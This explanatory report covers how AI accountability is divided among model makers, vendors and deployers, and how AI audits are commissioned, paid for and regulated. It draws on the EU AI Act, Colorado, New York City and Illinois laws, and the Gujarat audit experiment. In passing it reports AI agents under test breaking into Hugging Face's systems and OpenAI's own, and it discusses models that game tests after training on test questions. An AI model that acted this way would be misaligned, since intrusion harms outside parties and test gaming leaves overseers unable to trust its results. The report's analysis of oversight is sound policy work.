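The vendor prepares the technical documentation, which is the fullest account of the tool, for authorities and notified bodies, while the office gets the instructions. The instructions must state the tool's accuracy, but they need to include figures for particular groups only "when appropriate", and the vendor may not have thought of freelancers as a group.

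The office could calculate the figure itself from closed investigations if its files record how people earn their living. But it would have results only for claims that scored above 70, since nobody investigates the rest. The office could therefore learn how often the tool wrongly flags freelancers, but not how many false claims the tool misses.

### Where the chain breaks

Companies can lawfully withhold information. The duties to cooperate do not override trade secrets, and a former provider must give only the technical access that a customer could "reasonably" expect. If the vendor asks what proportion of the model's training documents came from self-employed people, the model company can answer that this is confidential, or it may not know.

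A model update can change how the vendor's tool behaves even when the vendor has changed nothing. Suppose the tool begins flagging more freelancers after the model company's March update. The system now behaves differently from the one the vendor assessed. If the assessment did not allow for such an update and the tool no longer meets the requirements, this may be a substantial modification that requires a new assessment. The vendor can check this only if it knows about the update. Article 53 requires the model company to keep its documentation current, but the vendor could easily miss a revised document on a website. The vendor would do better to have the model company promise, in their written agreement, to give advance warning of updates and keep the old version available while the vendor runs its tests.

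With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the vendor avoids this problem because its copy changes only when the vendor changes it. The vendor can also test the model freely, but it may have no one to ask about the model's training. Article 53 exempts makers of openly licensed models from the duty to document them for customers, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 25 exempts free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose models, from the need for a written agreement, so a vendor that downloads a general-purpose model still formally needs an agreement with its maker. But the maker may be a university group that has never heard of the vendor, and the only document between them may be a standard licence that disclaims all warranties. A careful vendor would probably have to do more testing of its own to make up for the missing information.

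### How contracts shift the duties

A contract can move money, information and work between companies, but it mostly can't change which company answers to the authorities. If the vendor pays the benefits office to write the instructions for use, the vendor is still the provider and is responsible for the instructions. The main exception is for a company that puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, which becomes the provider "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. Article 25 does not include this wording for companies that modify a system or change its purpose.

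The vendor can also limit its responsibility through how it describes the product. If it states in the instructions that the tool is unsuitable for people with irregular incomes, an office that scores freelancers anyway is violating those instructions. The Act partly limits this, because a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's sales material as well as its instructions. A vendor that promises in its brochure to check every claim in the city would have trouble relying on a warning in the manual.

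Bargaining power also affects how duties are divided, since a small vendor or a city office may have to accept a larger company's standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for agreements between providers and their suppliers. These would at least give the weaker side a reference to cite in negotiations.

### The comparison with cloud computing

Cloud companies have long divided security duties with their customers under the shared responsibility model. The cloud company protects its buildings, machines and core software, and the customer protects what it puts on them, including data, passwords and access settings. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine has to keep its operating system up to date, while one that uses a finished web application mostly has to manage its users' accounts.

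A similar chart would be useful for the fraud tool, at least to put in writing that the office is responsible for setting the threshold and training its investigators. But the comparison doesn't hold for faults that belong to both sides. If a cloud customer leaves a folder of files open to the public, the mistake is visible in the customer's settings, and the cloud company's machines have worked as promised. The harm from flagging a freelancer may instead come from combining the model's reading, the vendor's formula and the office's threshold, even if each is defensible by itself.

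Cloud customers can also rely on a fairly exact description of the service. An update to a storage service should leave their files unchanged, whereas an update to a language model could change every claim's score without breaking any promise in its documentation. And a cloud contract is mainly an agreement between two businesses about their own security. Claimants have signed nothing about the tool with the model company, the vendor or the office, so those three could agree on a division of duties that leaves nobody to check for wrongly stopped payments.

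### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 law imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers and required annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the replacement drops both requirements. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it.

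The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. Developers must tell deployers what a tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are and how to monitor it. They must also notify each deployer of important updates within a reasonable time. This covers the March update more explicitly than the AI Act does, but the notice goes to deployers. The vendor sits between the model company and the office, so it might not be told about an update unless its contract required notice.

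Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, they must explain the tool's part in it and how to request more information, including the tool's name, version number and developer. The person can have wrong data corrected and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the tool. An advice charity that collected version numbers from its clients' letters might notice that problems began with a particular update.

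Colorado does not require a conformity assessment or testing before sale. Developers have to disclose only the limitations they know of, so a company that has never tested its tool on freelancers has nothing to disclose about how it performs on them. Some EU rules also refer to known limitations, but the EU also requires testing.

Colorado's law deals directly with compensation, which the AI Act leaves to other laws. If someone sues over unlawful discrimination involving such a tool, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's own discriminatory acts, so a large vendor can't use its standard contract to make a city office pay for the vendor's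 discrimination. There is an exception for developers that met their disclosure duties and whose tool the deployer used in a way they never intended.

The law does not expand joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of those at fault. If the vendor went bankrupt, a claimant might lose the vendor's share. She would also have to show discrimination that Colorado law prohibits, and an irregular income alone would probably not be enough.

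She might not get that far, because the law excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". The benefits office would surely cite this exclusion. Her lawyer could reply that stopping someone's housing support is a decision about public benefits, whatever the software is for, and that the exclusion covers only controls that other laws require. The wording supports either reading, so the same tool could be high-risk in an EU city but largely exempt in Denver.

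### Evidence on how well deployers do their part

Nobody can yet measure how well deployers carry out these duties, because neither Articles 26 and 27 of the AI Act nor Colorado's new law has taken effect. The closest evidence comes from Widder and Nafus's interviews with developers, which suggest that some developers expect a lot of deployers but don't show whether deployers meet those expectations.

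Colorado should produce the first official enforcement figures. Starting in January 2028, its attorney general, who alone can enforce the new duties, must report each year how many cases the office has brought against developers and against deployers, and how often it let them fix a violation first. That requirement expires at the start of 2030, so there may be only two such reports. Legislators set aside $46,190 for the first year of work and assumed the attorney general would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. Because the office would have so little extra staff time, a low number of cases against deployers would be weak evidence that they were complying.

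## Outside auditors: access, payment and independence

European and Colorado law leave most checking to the companies themselves, so a buyer who wants a second opinion usually has to rely on an assessor the company has invited. Brundage and colleagues report that, for the most capable AI models, each developer and assessor negotiate a confidential contract. A company can use the contract's terms to shape the result at almost every step without asking anyone to lie.

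### How an outside assessment works

Suppose the fraud tool's vendor wants an audit to show to the 50 cities that use the tool. The vendor chooses the auditor, so it could talk to three firms and hire the one that asks the easiest questions. The two losing firms might conclude that they should ask easier questions to win the next contract. Readers may not learn who did the work, because developers often mention outside testers in a system card, the document that describes a new model's behaviour and risks, without naming them.

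The contract sets the scope of the audit. If the vendor asks only whether the tool treats men and women alike, the auditor can truthfully answer that it does without checking how it treats freelancers. Large developers run many versions of their models, so an auditor may find the flagship product well controlled while a riskier internal version goes unexamined. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". The finding about the flagship product is correct, but it would mislead anyone who applied it to the whole company.

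The company then decides how much access to give the assessor. An assessor with black-box access can only give the system inputs and study its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the model's written-out reasoning. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the trained parameters). Assessors may also need training data, source code, logs and internal documents.

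At the start of 2026, most assessors of frontier models had only black-box access, usually for a few weeks at most and often for days. Some developers changed a model partway through an assessment, which invalidated the earlier results. Companies often declined to promise not to train on the test questions, and a model that has seen the questions may pass the next test without being any safer.

The vendor being audited usually pays the auditor, an arrangement called auditee-pays. A flat fee that doesn't depend on the findings helps, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Working for free solves only part of this problem, because the auditor still needs permission to examine the developer's next model.

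The vendor will probably read a draft of the audit before anyone else does. This lets it correct factual mistakes and catch trade secrets the auditor might reveal by accident, but it can also dispute critical wording until the auditor gives in. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing the vendor's objections and the auditor's answers so that readers can see the exchange.

Finally, a vendor that decides whether an audit is published can advertise good reports and withhold bad ones. Suppose auditors found serious faults in half of all fraud tools and vendors withheld every one of those reports. All the published audits would then be favourable, and a city reading them would learn almost nothing about which tool to buy.

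### The four AI Assurance Levels

A report is more useful if the auditor states how much they had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of confidence for this purpose, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable to the company. In principle, an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

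| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still assumes | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly black-box access to one system, with some internal information | The company's statements are true | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, internal safety documents, records of past incidents, interviews across departments | The samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
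| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to every model, and authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Not feasible; possibly late 2027 |

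An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That wouldn't rule out an ability that more skilled testers could bring out. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks whether staff followed the release procedure. This should expose sloppiness and hand-picked results, though a determined fraudster could still deceive the auditor.

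The upper two levels are meant to detect deception. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for how the company used its computing power, and the tools for this are immature. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think countries might need it to verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Their dates for both levels are hopeful and are not firm forecasts, because they depend on large investments starting soon.

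For now, the paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would presumably gain work from the scheme. The levels describe what auditors should be able to detect, but nobody has yet measured how often auditors detect it.

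The fraud tool's vendor could hardly afford an AAL-2 audit, but its auditor could still list the assumptions it made. If the auditor wrote, "We assumed that the claims the vendor gave us were typical," a city with many freelancers would know to worry that its own claims might differ from the ones tested.

### METR's terms at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI then announced that it would work with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, on a third-party assessment of how the agents had behaved (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR set out its terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning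 and collaboration* (2026).

Three investigators, one from another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it.

OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already published for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded earlier misbehaviour during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repair. METR could therefore describe what the agents had done, but not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

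At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which are records of what each agent reasoned and did. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the last visit the investigators had about 1,300, which they believe covered the great majority of the relevant activity. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

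METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models and spent about $400,000 worth, as much as a whole AAL-1 audit might cost. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on one of the models involved in the incident. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, drew attention to both the free credits and the use of that model to read the transcripts. METR warns that the agents made errors, some of which it probably missed.

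OpenAI let METR describe the scope and terms of the work, but could redact any other information that wasn't already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than 100. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes. METR states at the start of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

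The investigators say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, since most assessors in its position probably feel it too and few would put it in writing.

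METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the report also appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, disagreed, blaming OpenAI rather than METR for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader called for access and editorial independence like the NTSB's, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Both views have some merit. OpenAI supplied better data when METR asked, and the report contains plenty that a company would prefer not to publicize. But OpenAI cooperated voluntarily and could have stopped after the first two days.

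The label "third-party assessment" could also mislead people. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* uses it for METR and Redwood's work, which it says informed OpenAI's own analysis. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The investigators had some of the access that AAL-2 calls for, such as raw reasoning and staff interviews, but only for six days and about one incident, so their work does not show that AAL-2 audits are already taking place.

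OpenAI kept more control over a review that METR published in October 2025. METR examined how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to release, for dangerous uses. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post about the review to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI's guidelines for the review covered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise.

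METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI only partly met a recommendation to set out clear criteria for deciding when a model's capabilities count as "High", the category that triggers concern. It replied that it had internal thresholds but did not share them. METR's post had mentioned that the draft and published versions of OpenAI's paper differed on this subject, but OpenAI had METR remove the passage because it considered drafts confidential. METR says the deletion didn't change its conclusions. A right of approval is even more worrying than a right to redact, because a company could use it to block an entire report.

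### The companies' case for confidentiality

Companies have real reasons to limit what assessors see and publish. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft. Test questions about biological weapons might help somebody build one. Privacy law and export controls restrict who may see certain records, and a developer may fear that an auditor who also works for its rivals will pass its ideas to them. METR also worries, in its footnote, that a company may choose to be less open if openness brings it nothing but bad headlines.

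Other industries have found ways to manage most of the risks of sharing sensitive information with outsiders. Companies routinely show sensitive records to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they pay to break into their networks. An AI auditor can work on the company's premises or on a monitored laptop, and the company can limit the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an assessor test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, but so far only on small systems that weren't in real use.

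If a report contains information too sensitive to publish, the auditor can give the full version to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, and publish a shorter one. METR once read an unredacted safety document from Anthropic and then told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. This gave readers an outside check on Anthropic's redactions, though they still had to trust METR's judgment.

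These arguments support withholding particular facts, but not giving the company influence over emphasis or tone. A better contract would list the kinds of information the company may remove, require each deletion to be marked in the text, and send disputes to a mediator. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count a refusal of access without good reason against the company, as financial auditors already can.

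### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

Probably the best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator.

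The regulator certified the auditors, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, often less than it cost to take the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

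The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
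- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. For nearly three-quarters of the plants, the auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where they would attract little notice. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

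Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution for the plants in the new system than for their other clients, so better auditors don't seem to explain the difference.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, a modest drop relative to how widely readings vary. The drop was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

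Gujarat's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a plant that was slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

Because the four changes were introduced together, Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each one contributed. Reported readings jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that part. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for some of the difference in pollution. When the researchers capped those readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They add that two years is a short time, and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

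### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over most directly to AI audits. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and who might check their work, so finding honest auditors is unlikely to be enough. The link to penalties probably carries over too, because even perfectly accurate AI audits could change nothing if no regulator or buyer acts on them.

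The comparison is weaker when it comes to measurement. Gujarat had a fixed limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for airborne particles, and a second team could repeat a reading with the same equipment a week or two later. Assessors of frontier models have no agreed threshold for a dangerous capability. Two competent teams may get different results because they worded their prompts differently or because the developer updated the model between tests, so back-checks could penalise an honest auditor.

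They would suit the fraud tool much better. A second auditor could take a random 20% of the benefits office's closed cases and recount how often the tool had wrongly flagged freelancers. Both auditors would count the same thing, and the files would not change between visits.

Gujarat's auditors also appear to have made up numbers. Brundage and colleagues don't accuse AI assessors of this, but they worry that assessors will soften their conclusions or avoid disclosures that could jeopardize their access. Back-checking the numbers would not catch an auditor who had agreed to leave out an awkward question.

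Random assignment also requires several qualified auditors to choose from. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and the plants were mostly textile factories with similar problems. Frontier AI has a handful of leading companies, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that perhaps a few hundred specialists work full-time on independent safety testing. If only one team knows how to test for biological risks, random assignment will change little. Auditors need time to learn a company's systems, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields. The law also required the Gujarat plants to accept an audit, whereas an AI company that takes part voluntarily can refuse an auditor it doesn't like.

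### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, fund them through fees from companies that opt in, and assign them to audits. Developers could no longer shop around for an auditor, and auditors would have less reason to please them. The weakness is that a company that expects a bad result can choose not to opt in. The memo also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A federal clearinghouse might be exposed to some of that influence too.

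Brundage and colleagues list other sources of money, including insurers, an industry-wide levy, a fund run by a regulator, and large businesses that use AI. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but an insurer cares about the losses it has to cover. It might pay for a thorough check on whether cities could sue the fraud tool's vendor, and take little interest in claimants who can't afford a lawyer. The group recommends no particular funding model because there is little evidence on any of them, but it wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

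Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a milder proposal from June 2026, would have frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure they had money and access. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The government could also block or delay a dangerous release.

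A duty to publish would stop companies from withholding unfavourable reviews. But the developer would engage the evaluator, so it would presumably still choose which one. Anthropic would be subject to these rules itself, so its support for them carries some weight, though a company can favour outside review and still prefer to pick the reviewer. Anthropic (2026) says that it is more confident about some parts of its framework than others.

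Private auditors may not be necessary for frontier companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with about five such companies to assess, a government body could be faster and more independent than a new private market. That would remove the commercial conflict of interest, as long as the body could hire enough specialists. For the thousands of smaller products like the fraud tool, a central fund and a list of approved auditors would probably be more practical.

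### Making auditing a profession

Financial auditors have duties to investors and the public that come before their duties to the client. AI assessors have only begun to write such rules. Several assessment organisations, including METR, launched the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on results.

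Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They are common in finance but awkward in a small field, where many of the people who understand frontier models recently worked for a company that builds them. Many also own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. Recent employees could still do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction.

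Limits on how much an auditor can earn from one client are hard to meet when there are few clients. Other fields often question a firm's independence once one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor paid equally by five frontier companies, with no other clients, would get 20% of its fees from each. It would have to find other clients or work under a looser limit.

Auditors should also not consult for the companies they audit. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen ended up checking work it had helped design. An AI firm that built a developer's safety tests and then certified them would be in a similar position.

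Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors and would show buyers which ones have the necessary skills. Stan reports that California's legislature has passed a bill to have the state certify AI verifiers by 2028. But accreditation does much less to stop competent auditors from skewing their reports to get hired again, unless somebody checks their work and takes certificates away. Gujarat's auditors already had certificates, required degrees and a limit on how long they could keep a client, and they still reported dirty plants as clean.

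Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States set up after Enron to inspect the auditors of public companies. The new body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The American board's inspectors still find auditors who tick boxes and overlook details. A board for AI auditors would probably learn more by repeating a sample of their tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, than by reading their paperwork.

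## What regulators do: requiring, licensing and checking audits

The pollution regulator in Gujarat required audits and certified the auditors, but it did not routinely repeat their measurements and rarely punished plants that were only slightly over the limit. An AI regulator has the same four tasks: requiring an audit, deciding who may carry it out, checking that audits take place and are sound, and acting on the findings. Governments often do one or two of these and neglect the others.

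### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes the law as the most developed audit mandate of its time, but adds that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether it applies to them.

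The city's rules make it fairly easy for an employer to decide that its hiring tool isn't covered. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. A company whose recruiters read every application and treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

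The audit itself centres on a number called the impact ratio. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool passes to the next stage, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. (If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median.) Suppose a tool screens 700 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
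|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 250 | 125 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 150 | 75 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 92 | 46% | 0.92 |
| Black women | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.56 |

Overall, the tool passes 50% of the men and 40% of the women, so the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a rough warning sign of discrimination, so a comparison by sex alone would not give that warning. But the ratio for Black women is only 0.56. A proper audit would show this, because the city's rules require ratios for combinations of sex and race as well as for each separately.

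The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.56 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, however, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the figure in a lawsuit. An employer that expects a bad result therefore has a good reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

Impact ratios also don't show whether the tool picks people who would do the job well, and the required categories omit age and disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that auditors may examine other features but don't have to, and that the rules leave them to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Practitioners have had difficulty even with the basic calculation. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list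 data reliability and the range of groups included among the issues that need attention. They work for an auditing firm that built software to automate these audits.

Still, a second auditor with the same files should get the same ratio. The city could therefore repeat a random sample of audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, if it knew which employers were supposed to have an audit.

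### How well the hiring law has worked

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates. The title refers to how hard these numbers are to interpret. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, but it also may not use such a tool or may have decided that its tool is exempt, and an outsider can't tell which.

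Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Those tools may have treated groups similarly, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may also explain the result, since employers with worse figures could have chosen not to publish them.

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective audit regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of the tools it covers, and auditors had trouble getting data. Interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues distinguish four roles that auditors had taken on, and recommend clearer definitions and metrics, and more accountability. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but the small number of published audits fits their account. *Auditing the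 Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, citing Groves and colleagues, reports 19 in the first six months.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints and its inaccurate reviews of employers.

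*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's summary, reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems. The department had received only two complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to find out what would happen to a complaint, only three reached the right place.

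Applicants often don't know when software has rejected them, so two complaints in a city of more than eight million people are weak evidence that employers are complying. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing. An employer that ignores the law completely is therefore less likely to attract attention than one that posts a flawed audit.

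The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. That study may eventually help to show whether hiring has become any fairer, which the earlier studies did not address. A simpler fix would be to give the department a list of employers to check, by requiring those that use hiring software to file a short notice saying so, with their reasons if they consider it exempt.

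### Illinois: a required audit without licensed auditors

Illinois has avoided the problem of employers exempting themselves because its law applies to only a few very large companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Its audit requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

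Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in America to require outside audits of large AI developers. California and New York use the same size thresholds but require no audit. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it.

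From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risks". The Act limits these to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model contributes to it by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

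From the same date, the developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted copies of what the developer has published. For security, the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
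- any important departures from the requirements, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have
- the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

This is a clear improvement on system cards that mention outside testers without naming them. But the auditor only has to check whether the developer kept its promises, not whether those promises are adequate. NYU Stern's centre points out that some current frameworks make commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer can keep that promise without consulting anyone. The Act may even encourage vagueness, because a developer can be fined for breaking its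 own framework and can reduce that risk by promising less.

The developer receives the full report and must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe each redaction and give its reasons as far as it safely can.

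The two state bodies can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too. Another clause exempts "any unredacted version" they hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain one sometimes, though the Act doesn't explain how. A regulator that can't read the whole report will struggle to judge whether the redactions were reasonable.

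Illinois does not license these auditors. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards, show competence, and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the results. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer.

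In *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times, 2026), James and Chase Malackowski describe a shortage of suitable firms. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written framework but would have to build expertise in frontier models. Specialist testing groups have that expertise, but they mostly test models rather than check compliance, and many have research ties to the developers. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company, so they would probably benefit from the new profession they call for. They also overstate the Act by saying it forbids such research ties. It forbids only financial interests, and it leaves open whether free credits like those METR accepted from OpenAI would count.

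Trade groups argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. NYU Stern's centre replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the requirement will encourage people to develop the skills. It probably will produce more auditors, but New York City's mandate did too, and those auditors couldn't agree on who was a legitimate auditor. The centre sensibly suggests that the state publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

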